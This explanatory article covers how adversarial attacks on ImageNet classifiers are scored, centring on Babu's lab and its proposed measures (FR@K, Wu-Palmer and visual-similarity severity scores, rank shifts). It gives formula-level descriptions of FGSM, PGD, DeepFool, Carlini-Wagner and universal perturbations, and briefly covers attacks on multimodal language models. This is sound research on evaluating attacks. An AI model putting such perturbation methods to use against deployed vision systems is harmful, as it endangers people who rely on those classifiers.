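# R. Venkatesh Babu's group on judging adversarial attacks by more than fooling rate

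## How attacks on image classifiers work and how they are scored

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture. An adversarial attack changes the picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier names something else. Researchers usually grade such attacks by fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted label changes. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) concluded that fooling rate is not good enough, because it counts a dog mistaken for another breed of dog the same as a dog mistaken for a vehicle. They proposed three further measures.

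Konda Reddy Mopuri and Vaisakh Shaj, the paper's first two authors, contributed equally, and R. Venkatesh Babu is the third author. They wrote it at the Video Analytics Lab of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. Babu leads the lab, now called the Vision and AI Lab, and Mopuri did a doctorate there from 2012 to 2018. The paper doesn't credit the argument to any one of them, so it belongs to all three. They published a two-page version in June 2020 in the workshop proceedings of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, and released the full text with the experiments separately.

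### From pixels to a ranked list of classes

A digital colour image is a long list of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of a widely used classifier of the period, contains about 268,000 numbers. The classifier is a neural network that passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score for each class it knows. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a function called softmax then converts the raw scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest value. Sorting the values from high to low ranks every class, so one can compare any class's rank before and after an attack.

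Most work in this area uses networks that rank the same 1,000 classes, which come from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest in detail. The organisers supplied about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. They took the classes from WordNet, a database that files each word meaning under a more general one (a whippet under dogs, dogs under animals), and chose them so that no class sits above another in that hierarchy. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the set has had 120 breeds since then.

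Dog breeds make up 12% of the classes, which Mopuri and colleagues regard as an unwanted bias. A network trained on this set has no general "dog" label, only labels for breeds, so a small change to the image that switches the prediction from one breed to another counts as a full error.

### Perturbations and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the problem in deep networks. They picked a wrong label, searched for the smallest change to the picture that would make the network give it, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. On images of handwritten digits, computed changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left it at 51%. Researchers still study the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes it similarly,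 with a network that labels one picture "panda" but gives a different answer for a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

The computed change is called an adversarial perturbation. The pre-attack label is the class the network predicts for the clean image, and the post-attack label is the class it predicts for the changed image. A flip occurs when the two labels differ.

An attacker free to change anything could paste in a photograph of a truck, so a fair test needs a limit on how much may change, called the perturbation budget. The usual budget limits the largest change to any single value (the max norm). With a budget of 10, every one of the image's 268,000 numbers may rise or fall by up to 10 steps out of 255. Mopuri and colleagues used this budget for most of their attacks. Another common measure is straight-line distance (the L2 norm), the square root of the sum of the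 squared changes. Both are used to approximate whether a person would notice the change, though Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the classifier must output a particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder because an untargeted attacker can use whichever wrong label is easiest to produce. The added difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner tested their attack with a random target class, the easiest one and the most difficult one.

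### Fooling rate and robust accuracy

For N test images, fooling rate is

FR = (1/N) × (number of images whose post-attack label ≠ pre-attack label).

The true label appears nowhere in this formula. Fooling rate is a measure of how often the attack moves the network off its own earlier answer, right or wrong. Robust accuracy does use the true label:

RA = (1/N) × (number of images whose post-attack label = true label).

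Robust accuracy is a network's accuracy under attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that a network trained for resistance kept 46% accuracy under the paper's strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Papers on defences tend to report robust accuracy, and papers on attacks tend to report fooling rate.

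Fooling rate and robust accuracy do not always add up to 100%. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 clean images correctly. An attack changes the labels of 60 of those 70, and also changes 10 of the 30 wrong labels to other wrong labels. The fooling rate is 70% and the robust accuracy is 10%. The remaining 20 images keep the wrong labels they had before the attack. Mopuri and colleagues avoided this complication by testing on 10,000 validation images that the networks already classified correctly. On such a set, every changed label is an error, so the two percentages add up to 100. Their criticisms of fooling rate on this test set therefore apply to robust accuracy as well.

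Both scores depend on the attack as well as the network, so a weak attack makes a network look strong. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of images. A low fooling rate is therefore poor evidence of safety unless someone has tried hard to raise it.

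Neither formula measures how bad the wrong label is. The ImageNet organisers once used a score that did. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers considered confusing two breeds of dog less harmful than confusing a dog with a container ship, so they scored each error by how far up the WordNet hierarchy one must climb to find a category that covers both the true class and the predicted one. They dropped the score in 2012 because it ranked the competing entries in the same order as plain error counts did. That counts against severity scores, but only to a limited extent, because the entries were classifiers making ordinary mistakes on ordinary photographs. An attacker chooses the method that produces the mistakes, and methods with different aims may produce different kinds of mistakes.

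### Attacks that use up a fixed budget

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu compared seven attacks that dated from 2014 to 2018 and were standard at the time. Several of them use the loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are for a given label, and it is usually minus the logarithm of the score for that label. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Training uses gradients to adjust the network, whereas an attacker uses them to adjust the picture and leaves the network unchanged.

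Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest of the seven, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where x is the image, y its true label, J the loss, ∇J the gradient with respect to the pixels and ε the budget. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, so almost every pixel value moves by the whole budget, up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small moves can do so much. If a unit in the network adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, then n nudges of size ε, all in the harmful direction, shift the sum by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to any one of them stays at ε.

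A single step gives only a crude approximation, and a larger budget improves it little. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports FGSM error rates on ImageNet of roughly 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones and clipped the picture back to within the budget after each. They observed that on ImageNet, attacks that only push the network away from the right answer can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. This concern anticipates the argument of 2020. Their iterative least-likely-class method, which Mopuri, Shaj and Babu abbreviate to I-FGSM-LL, therefore uses each step to raise the score of the class that the network ranked last for the clean image.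 That class is usually very unlike the true one, so the network might label a dog an airplane. The attack is targeted, but fooling rate counts any change of label as a success, even if the new label isn't the target.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, also takes many small steps, but only away from the true label:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

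Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection that returns the picture to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. They started the search from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The procedure continues after the predicted class changes, which is important for judging severity. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's score, so each further step is meant to lower that score, even after another class has taken first place. The calculation does not depend on which class that is.

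### Attacks that seek the smallest change

DeepFool turns the problem round. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set no budget and asked for the smallest perturbation r, in straight-line distance, that changes the label at all:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

The network divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with one label. The algorithm treats the borders around the current image as flat, computes the distance to each, and moves the image to the nearest one. Real borders curve, so it repeats the calculation from the new position until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image just across the border. The new label is whichever class lies on the other side of the nearest border.

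The attack of Carlini and Wagner, CW for short, reaches a similar end by a different route. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation and g is a function that falls to zero or below exactly when the network gives the target label. The constant c sets the trade between a small change and a successful one, and a search over values of c finds the smallest that still works. In the default setting, g offers no reward for a wide margin: once the target class draws level with its closest rival, the only thing left to improve is the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner designed the attack for chosen targets. Mopuri and colleagues ran a variant meant to push the pre-attack label down the ranking.

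FGSM, I-FGSM-LL and PGD are given a budget for how much they can change an image, and PGD keeps using it after the label has changed, while DeepFool and CW stop close to the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were about 13 times smaller than those of FGSM, tuned to fool 90% of images, on one ImageNet network and 25 times smaller on another.

Fooling rate is less informative for attacks that keep enlarging their change until the label flips than for attacks with a fixed budget, because the former score close to 100% almost by construction. The useful measure for them is the size of the change, which the DeepFool paper reports. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu did not impose their budget of 10 on DeepFool or CW, since neither method takes a budget. They therefore compared attacks working under different constraints, though they chose a version of CW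 whose average perturbation was similar in size to the others.

### One perturbation for every image

The five attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. An image-agnostic attack computes a single perturbation and adds it to every picture, so the attacker needs no further calculation for new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that such perturbations exist in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Their method (UAP) goes through a set of training images one at a time. When the current perturbation fails to flip an image, UAP uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would flip it, then projects the total back to within the budget. It repeats these passes until the fooling rate on the training images reaches a preset level.

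So the method uses fooling rate both to decide when to stop and to score the result. With a max-norm limit of 10 and 10,000 training images, the perturbations changed the predicted label for between 78% and 94% of validation images, depending on the network. The networks also gave most perturbed images one of a few "dominant" labels, though the method was not designed to cause this.

The last of the seven is the lab's own. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, wanted a universal perturbation from an attacker who has the network but none of its training images. Without images there are no labels to flip, so their method, GD-UAP, works on the inside of the network instead. It feeds in the perturbation alone and adjusts it, within a max-norm budget of 10, to make the units in many layers respond as strongly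 as possible:

Loss = −log(‖l₁(δ)‖ × ‖l₂(δ)‖ × … × ‖l_K(δ)‖),

where lᵢ(δ) is the response of layer i and K is the number of layers. Added to a real photograph, the perturbation sets off the same spurious responses, which corrupt the features that later layers depend on until the final answer changes. The formula contains no label of any kind, neither the one to leave nor the one to reach.

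## The group's case for measuring how bad a flip is

Mopuri and colleagues illustrate their case with a picture that GoogLeNet, one of their four networks, labels "mixing bowl" before any attack. Each of the seven attacks changes that label. DeepFool changes it to "eggnog", a drink that ImageNet's photographs always show in some kind of bowl. Other attacks change it to "thimble", "wool" or "viaduct". Fooling rate counts each of these changes as one flip, even though a thimble is at least round and hollow and a viaduct looks nothing like a bowl.

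### Why some flips might count for more

The group starts from the premises that fooling rate doesn't reflect which wrong label the classifier gives, and that some wrong labels do more harm than others. Someone sorting holiday photographs may not mind if the software names the wrong breed of dog, whereas a car that misreads a stop sign can kill someone. Mopuri and colleagues add that household, commercial and military users will tolerate different amounts of confusion. They accept that a robust classifier shouldn't change its answer at all, and that by that standard every flip is equal, but their claim is about the harm errors do once people rely on the classifier.

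Both premises are hard to dispute. The group also claims that ImageNet itself inflates the score, but that claim needs numerical evidence. ImageNet's 120 dog breeds give an attacker many easy ways to change a dog's label. Mopuri and colleagues point out that strong attacks such as PGD reach fooling rates above 85% partly through such mix-ups. They worry that these figures make classifiers look cruder than they are, to other researchers and "more importantly to the policy makers".

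Flips between dog breeds cannot, however, explain a fooling rate of 85% on their own. Dogs make up about 12% of the pictures in a test set with equal numbers per class, so turning every dog into another breed would add only about 12 percentage points to the fooling rate. The criticism holds only if ImageNet has many similar classes besides the dogs.

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, sorted the 1,000 labels into 11 groups drawn from WordNet, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and devices. On 3,000 pictures, they counted how often an attack changed the label and how often it changed the group, which they call semantic success. DeepFool changed the label of 98.3% of the pictures on the ResNet50 network but moved only 35.8% to another group. Another 62.5% received a wrong label from the right group. Of the 390 dog pictures, 352 were labelled as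 another breed, which accounts for about 12 of those 62.5 points, so most of the milder flips involved pictures of other things. The groups are broad, though (devices alone has 172 labels), and two devices can be very different, so 62.5% is a high estimate of how many flips were mild.

### FR@K: how far the old label falls

The first of the group's three measures, FR@K (fooling rate at rank K), uses the network's full ranking of classes:

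FR@K = (1/N) × (number of images whose pre-attack label is outside the top K classes after the attack).

With K = 1 this is ordinary fooling rate. With K = 5, an image counts only if the old label has dropped to sixth place or lower. The paper contains a small slip here. It puts the number of classes that must then outrank the old label at K−1 or more, but a label outside the top K has at least K classes above it. (With K = 1, the paper's version would require no class at all to outrank the old label, and nothing would have flipped.)

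The group interprets FR@K as a measure of how much of the visual evidence for the old class an attack has destroyed. Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu had measured similar shifts in rank in 2019. FR@K does not measure which classes moved up. A terrier image whose original label falls to 51st place behind 50 other dog breeds counts the same as one whose label falls behind 50 kinds of vehicle and machine. ImageNet has about 120 breeds, so the label could fall behind only other breeds even at K = 100. FR@K therefore does not remove the bias the group complained of.

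### QI-Wup: distance in meaning

The second measure does depend on the new label. It uses Wu-Palmer similarity, which compares two meanings by their positions in the WordNet hierarchy:

Wup(a, b) = 2 × depth(shared ancestor) / (depth(a) + depth(b)).

Depth is the number of levels from the top of the hierarchy, and the shared ancestor is the most specific category that contains both meanings. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a manual page for a Python text-processing library, uses dog and cat as an example. Their shared ancestor is "carnivore". If the top category, "entity", is level 1, carnivore is at level 12 and both dog and cat are at level 14. The similarity is 2 × 12 / (14 + 14) = 0.857. Any meaning has a similarity of 1 with itself.

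QI-Wup is the share of images that an attack pushes below a chosen similarity:

QI-Wup = (1/N) × (number of images with Wup(pre-attack label, post-attack label) < Tₛ).

The letters stand for "quantized inverse". The score is inverse because low similarity raises it, and quantized because each image counts as either 0 or 1. Mopuri and colleagues set the threshold Tₛ to 0.7 for their main comparison. An image that keeps its label has a similarity of 1, so it counts as 0.

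### QI-Vis: distance in looks

Two things can look alike and mean something quite different. No equivalent of WordNet exists for appearance, and asking people to compare 1,000 classes in pairs would take almost 500,000 judgements. The group therefore took visual similarity from the classifier itself. The final layer of the network holds one list of weights per class. A class scores highest when the signals reaching that layer follow the same pattern as its weights, so the list works as a template for the class. For classes i and j with weight lists Wᵢ and Wⱼ, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

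Vis(i, j) = (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖).

QI-Vis is the share of images whose old and new labels have a visual similarity below a threshold Tᵥ, which the group set to 0.1. This is much lower than 0.7 because most templates are nearly unrelated. In GoogLeNet, the similarities range from about −0.25 to 1, and 95% are below 0.1.

QI-Wup and QI-Vis can give different results for the same flip. In one of the paper's examples, DeepFool makes GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, a large fruit with a knobbly skin. Their Wu-Palmer similarity is 0.46, so the flip is severe by meaning, but it isn't severe by looks because their visual similarity is 0.23, well above 0.1 and close to the 0.25 between mixing bowl and eggnog.

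A drawback of QI-Vis is that it judges each network's errors by a standard taken from that same network. If a network had learned that two unrelated classes look alike, confusing them would not count against it. Mopuri and colleagues reply that similarities are largely consistent across their four networks, with an average variance of 0.0006 for a pair of classes. That is a standard deviation of about 0.024, which is small, but the threshold is only 0.1 and most similarities are close to zero anyway. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) argue instead that similarities drawn from weights differ between networks and therefore make a poor common reference for comparing them.

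### The versions for targeted attacks

For a targeted attack, the relevant distance is between the target label and the label the model predicts. In a supplement, Mopuri and colleagues suggest that an attack could count as successful if these two labels are close. An attack that aims for "ambulance" and produces "fire engine" would then count.

The printed formulas do the reverse. Both targeted versions give a score of 1 when the similarity between target and post-attack label is *below* the threshold, which means that they count misses. Turning the inequality round makes them fit the text:

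targeted success = (1/N) × (number of images with Wup(target label, post-attack label) ≥ Tₛ).

The same correction applies to the visual version. (Filus and Cruz-Duarte's printed formula for the targeted success rate has the same reversal, though their results plainly count hits.)

### How often and how far

QI-Wup combines two quantities that a reader may want to see separately. The three attacks below are hypothetical, and each runs on 100 images.

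| Invented attack | Labels flipped | Severe flips | Fooling rate | QI-Wup | Severe share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 19 | 95% | 19% | 20% |
| B | 60 | 30 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 38 | 19 | 38% | 19% | 50% |

Attack A wins on fooling rate and B wins on QI-Wup. This is the kind of reversal that Mopuri and colleagues had in mind, and for someone who can live with mild errors B really is the greater danger. But A and C have the same QI-Wup for different reasons. A flips nearly everything and does little damage each time, while C flips far fewer labels and half of its flips are severe. The last column separates them, since QI-Wup is the fooling rate multiplied by the severe share of flips:

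0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.19.

A high QI-Wup can therefore come from a strong attack or from a vicious one, and the number alone doesn't tell the reader which.

Researchers who study ordinary classification errors face the same difficulty. *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) reviews two common averages of the distance between the true and predicted classes in a hierarchy. One average covers only the mistakes, so a classifier can score better by making many additional small mistakes, which bring the average down. The other covers all images, including those classified correctly, and mostly follows accuracy.

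Their results on iNaturalist-19, a set of plant and animal photographs, show how averaging distance over mistakes alone can make a less accurate network look better. A network with standard training classified 71% of the images correctly, and its mistakes had an average distance of 2.23. A network trained by a method that builds in the hierarchy classified only 37% correctly, but its mistakes had a lower average distance of 1.99. Averaged over all images, the distance was 0.65 for the standard network and 1.24 for the other.

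QI-Wup averages over all images, so it resembles the latter kind. Switching to the severe share of flips would bring in the former problem, because an attack that flipped only two labels, both severely, would score 100%. Sani and Anand propose a single score that compares the whole ranking of classes with the order that the hierarchy implies. A simpler remedy for attacks is to report fooling rate and QI-Wup side by side, so that readers can divide QI-Wup by fooling rate to get the severe share.

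### Where the thresholds come from

Mopuri and colleagues recommend choosing Tₛ to suit the setting where the classifier will be used, but they chose their own values by plotting the similarities of all pairs of ImageNet classes. They put each threshold near the bend in the curve, with about 95% of pairs below it. The two thresholds, 0.7 and 0.1, are therefore comparable, but neither reflects how much harm an error would do.

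Nearly all wrong labels therefore count as severe. If an attack chose wrong labels at random, about 95% of its flips would qualify. At these settings, the measures mainly distinguish attacks that change the label to a close neighbour of the original class from attacks that change it to any other class.

The dog breeds also affect where the 0.7 line falls. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, so 5% is about 25,000. The 120 breeds form 7,140 pairs, and the group found high similarity across all of them. If all of those pairs score above 0.7, they make up more than a quarter of the pairs above the line. Without the breeds, the 95% point would be lower, and fewer flips among the remaining classes would count as severe. A percentile taken from ImageNet therefore keeps some of the imbalance the measures were meant to correct.

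The result also depends on how detailed WordNet is. Dog and cat score 0.857, well above the 0.7 threshold, but ImageNet's labels are more specific than "dog" and "cat". If a breed of dog and a breed of cat each lie three levels further down, their similarity is 24/34, or 0.71, and the flip is mild. One more level on the dog's side lowers the similarity to 24/35, or 0.69, and makes the flip severe, even though the animals are the same. According to NLTK, its Wu-Palmer scores do not always agree with those of another common program, so the choice of software could also change how a flip near the threshold is classified.

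### Distance in WordNet and harm

A more basic problem is that distance in a hierarchy of meanings is a poor guide to harm. The group's own example of a harmful error is a misread stop sign. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign has confused two kinds of road sign, which any sensible hierarchy would place close together. Mistaking it for a red balloon is about as dangerous, though the distance is much greater. Wu-Palmer similarity is also symmetric, but mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is much worse than the reverse. QI-Wup can't express such differences at any threshold, though a table of the harm from mistaking each class for each other class could.

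Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested whether the WordNet hierarchy is a good guide to which classes are alike by comparing it with three pretrained models: BERT and TinyLLAMA, which learned from text, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. Each model turns a class name into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures how similar the classes are. For every ImageNet class, the researchers picked the most similar and the least similar other class, once with WordNet and once with each model. They then ran five targeted attacks on three image classifiers, with those classes as targets. They reasoned that if a source measures similarity well, attacks should easily reach the targets it rates most similar and seldom reach those it rates least similar. The table gives the average share of images on which the attack hit its target.

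| Source of similarity | Most similar class as target | Least similar class as target |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% |
| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% |

WordNet picked near classes as well as CLIP did and better than the two text models. It was the worst at picking distant classes, because attacks hit its supposedly hardest targets most often. The averages understate the gap, since PGD hit almost every target regardless of which source had picked it. With the Carlini-Wagner attack on the MobileNetV2 network, the hit rate was 24% for WordNet's distant targets and 9% for CLIP's. CLIP's distant targets were not easier to hit than WordNet's in any of the 15 combinations of attack and classifier.

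Filus and Cruz-Duarte attribute the weakness to the shape of the hierarchy. Many distant classes share only a very general ancestor and so get identical scores, which makes the choice of the "least similar" class partly arbitrary. This matters less for QI-Wup than for picking targets, because QI-Wup depends only on which side of 0.7 a pair's score falls, and ties among very distant classes all fall on the same side. The 2025 result gives some support to using WordNet to recognise mild flips, but counts against using it to rank severe ones. The result measures how closely each source matches image classifiers on similarity, so it doesn't show how harmful a flip is.

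### Later scoring rules

Other researchers soon adopted the idea. Shamsabadi and colleagues reported the 2020 measure, under the name "semantic damage", at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their main score was the group-based success rate, which they used to evaluate their own attack, FilterFool, alongside older ones. Groups remove the need for a threshold, but someone still has to decide what belongs in each group. Dogs are one of the 11 groups and "other mammals" another, so mistaking a dog for a cat counts as a severe error. Under Wu-Palmer similarity with a threshold of 0.7, confusing the general terms "dog" and "cat" counts as a mild one, even though both rules rely on WordNet. Shamsabadi and colleagues also noticed that many changes of group were confusions between devices and the group that holds implements and containers, which few people would call serious.

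By 2026 many researchers were testing multimodal language models, which take in a picture and reply in sentences. These models have no fixed list of classes, so an attack has no label to flip and must be judged by some measure of similarity. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model to rate the similarity of two captions from 0 to 1. One caption is for the altered picture, and the other is for the picture that the attacker wanted the model to see. The attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.5. This test is close to the targeted measure of 2020, with the direction of the inequality corrected.

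The threshold of 0.5 follows earlier papers and, like the 0.7 used in 2020, is not based on how serious an error is. Readers can check how much the results depend on it, because Nie and colleagues also report the average rating, which needs no threshold, and give results for other thresholds in an appendix.

Success rates depend on the rating threshold and the instructions given to the judging model, and both vary between papers. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) has a default threshold of 0.3 for the same kind of rating, so its success rates are not comparable with those at 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) instructs the judge to look for the same main subject and ignore fine-grained details, so two captions that differ only in the breed of a dog should still receive a high rating. For attacks on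 language models more generally, *COPEX* (2026) reports an average success rate of 76.7% under fixed rules and 83.3% when a language model judges the meaning of the output, and recommends that benchmark reports state the scoring method for each attack.

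## What the measures showed about attacks, networks and defences

Before the 2020 paper, Babu's lab was already measuring the damage attacks do beyond changing the predicted label. Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) argued in *FDA* that attacks which work only on a network's final scores leave much of the original image's information intact inside the network. Fooling rate doesn't measure this, so they proposed two additional metrics.

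### Two ranks for every flip

Both scores use the network's ranking of all its classes. Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the pre-attack label's rank after the attack, and New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the post-attack label's rank before it. Suppose a network ranks "terrier" first, "hound" second and "truck" 700th. An attack that swaps terrier and hound scores 2 on both measures. An attack that moves truck to first place and terrier to second has an NLOR of 700 but still has an OLNR of 2. Ganeshan and colleagues averaged each score over the images that an attack fooled. OLNR is closely related to the later FR@K, which counts the images whose OLNR is greater than K.

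They also introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which targets the network's internal responses instead of its final scores. In each layer, it weakens the responses that were above average for the clean picture and strengthens the rest, on the assumption that strong responses support the current prediction. They compared it with three versions of PGD. PGD-ML lowers the score of the most likely label, PGD-LL raises the score of the least likely one, and PGD-CW uses Carlini and Wagner's objective to push the highest-scoring other label above the original one. All four attacks ran for five iterations and could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The table gives the results for VGG-16, an ImageNet network.

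| Attack | Fooling rate | NLOR | OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-CW | 99.9% | 6 | 29 |
| PGD-ML | 99.9% | 57 | 308 |
| PGD-LL | 93.8% | 540 | 218 |
| FDA | 97.8% | 433 | 455 |

By fooling rate, PGD-CW ties for first place and FDA comes third. Yet after PGD-CW, the old label still ranks around 29th out of 1,000 on average, and the label that replaced it had ranked around sixth before the attack. A larger budget changes this less than one might expect. *Supplementary for FDA*, by Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, reports that with 20 iterations and a limit of 16, the old label's average new rank (OLNR) is 74 after PGD-CW and 926 after FDA.

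PGD-LL's high NLOR is less informative. The attack aims at the class the network ranked last, so its NLOR mostly reflects how often it reached its target. With the larger budget, its NLOR is 998, almost the maximum.

Averaging only over fooled images can also make an attack that rarely works look severe, the same drawback that Sani and Anand found in averages over mistakes. One of the supplement's tests used CIFAR-10 and a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method to resist attacks. FDA fooled 7% of the images and PGD-CW 29%, but FDA had the higher NLOR (3.7 against 2.0) and the higher OLNR (2.9 against 2.5). Judging which attack was the greater threat to that network would also require the fooling rate.

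### Defended networks and captions

Ganeshan and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 network defended by adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which trains a network to give similar raw scores to the clean and perturbed versions of a picture. With a limit of 8, PGD-CW fooled the network on 87% of images and FDA on 80%, but FDA pushed the old label down to rank 82 on average, compared with 11 for PGD-CW. With a limit of 16, however, PGD-ML pushed the old label further down than FDA did (rank 302 against 241), although FDA's new labels came from much lower in the original ranking (rank 260 against 42).

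Rank measures can also show that a defence helps when the fooling rate barely changes. Ganeshan and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception-V3 network and one trained on adversarial images, both with a limit of 8. PGD-ML's fooling rate was 99.9% on the ordinary network and 97.9% on the defended one, but the old label's average new rank was 671 on the ordinary network and only 282 on the defended one. The defence helped much less against FDA, where the average rank was 768 on the ordinary network and 630 on the defended one. The comparison is rough, because the attacks took ten small steps on one network and five larger steps on the other.

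The captioning test is the most persuasive part of the 2019 paper, because it measures damage to a different task. Show-and-Tell, a program that describes pictures in sentences, was developed from an Inception-V3 network trained on ImageNet and then trained further for captioning. Ganeshan and colleagues computed their perturbations on the original Inception-V3 and gave the perturbed pictures to Show-and-Tell. They scored the captions by CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. Captions for clean pictures scored 103, and those for pure noise scored 3. The table shows the caption scores beside the results of the same attacks, with the same budget, on Inception-V3.

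| Attack | Fooling rate | NLOR | OLNR | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ML | 99.9% | 127 | 671 | 48 |
| PGD-LL | 99.1% | 952 | 327 | 47 |
| FDA | 100% | 581 | 768 | 5 |

The fooling rates of PGD and FDA are within one percentage point of each other, but captions of the PGD images kept almost half of their original score, while captions of the FDA images scored little better than captions of noise. This supports the lab's criticism of fooling rate without relying on WordNet or a similarity threshold.

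The captioning results also count against using the two rank measures as general measures of damage. PGD-ML and PGD-LL differ greatly on both measures, yet they harmed the captions equally. PGD-ML and FDA have fairly similar OLNRs, yet only FDA made the captions unusable. This is probably because a captioning program uses the network's internal features, which FDA attacks directly, rather than its ranking of 1,000 classes.

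### Seven attacks on four networks

For the 2020 paper, Mopuri and colleagues tested seven attacks on CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images that the networks classified correctly. They calculated FR@K for seven values of K from 1 to 100, plotted the results as curves and measured the area under each one. A large area means that the original label usually drops far down the network's ranking.

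| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| I-FGSM-LL | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| UAP | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| CW | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool has a very high fooling rate but almost no area. Across all 10,000 images, it never pushed the old label below third place, and it nearly always just swapped the top two labels. This was predictable from the algorithm, which stops just past the nearest decision boundary. CW behaved similarly.

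PGD has the largest area on every network, but the order of the other attacks varies by network. FGSM is second on CaffeNet and third from last on ResNet-152. Mopuri and colleagues observe that the areas generally shrink as the networks become more sophisticated, which they attribute to better design. The areas shrink steadily only for I-FGSM-LL and GD-UAP. PGD does more damage to ResNet-152 than to VGG-19, and UAP does more to VGG-19 than to CaffeNet or GoogLeNet. Four networks that differ in many ways are too few to show which design features help.

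Measured by QI-Wup, the share of images flipped to a label distant in meaning, the two image-agnostic attacks did strong damage on every network. Among the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, I-FGSM-LL did the most damage, as its choice of target would suggest, and DeepFool and CW did the least. FGSM did more semantic damage than DeepFool despite a lower fooling rate, which is the reversal the group had set out to find.

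Mopuri and colleagues attribute the result for image-agnostic attacks to dominant labels, a small set of classes to which the network assigns most perturbed images. When they applied UAP to all 50,000 validation images, GoogLeNet's predictions covered only 17% of the 1,000 classes. A new label that hardly depends on the image will usually be unrelated to the old one. Nearly all random wrong labels would count as severe at the group's threshold, so UAP and GD-UAP may score high more because their new labels depend little on the original class than because the attacks are especially good at causing severe errors. The errors are still severe, but an attack can get a high score without being designed to cause them.

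### Which network looks safest

ResNet-152 had the lowest QI-Wup of the four networks and the highest QI-Vis, so it looks like the safest choice if severity means distance in meaning, but the worst if it means visual distance. GoogLeNet had the lowest QI-Vis.

Part of the conflict may come from how the group measured visual similarity. They computed it from each network's own weights but applied the same threshold of 0.1 to all four networks. They justified that threshold with a graph of GoogLeNet's similarities. If ResNet-152's similarities tend to be lower, more of its flips will count as severe even if the mistakes are no worse.

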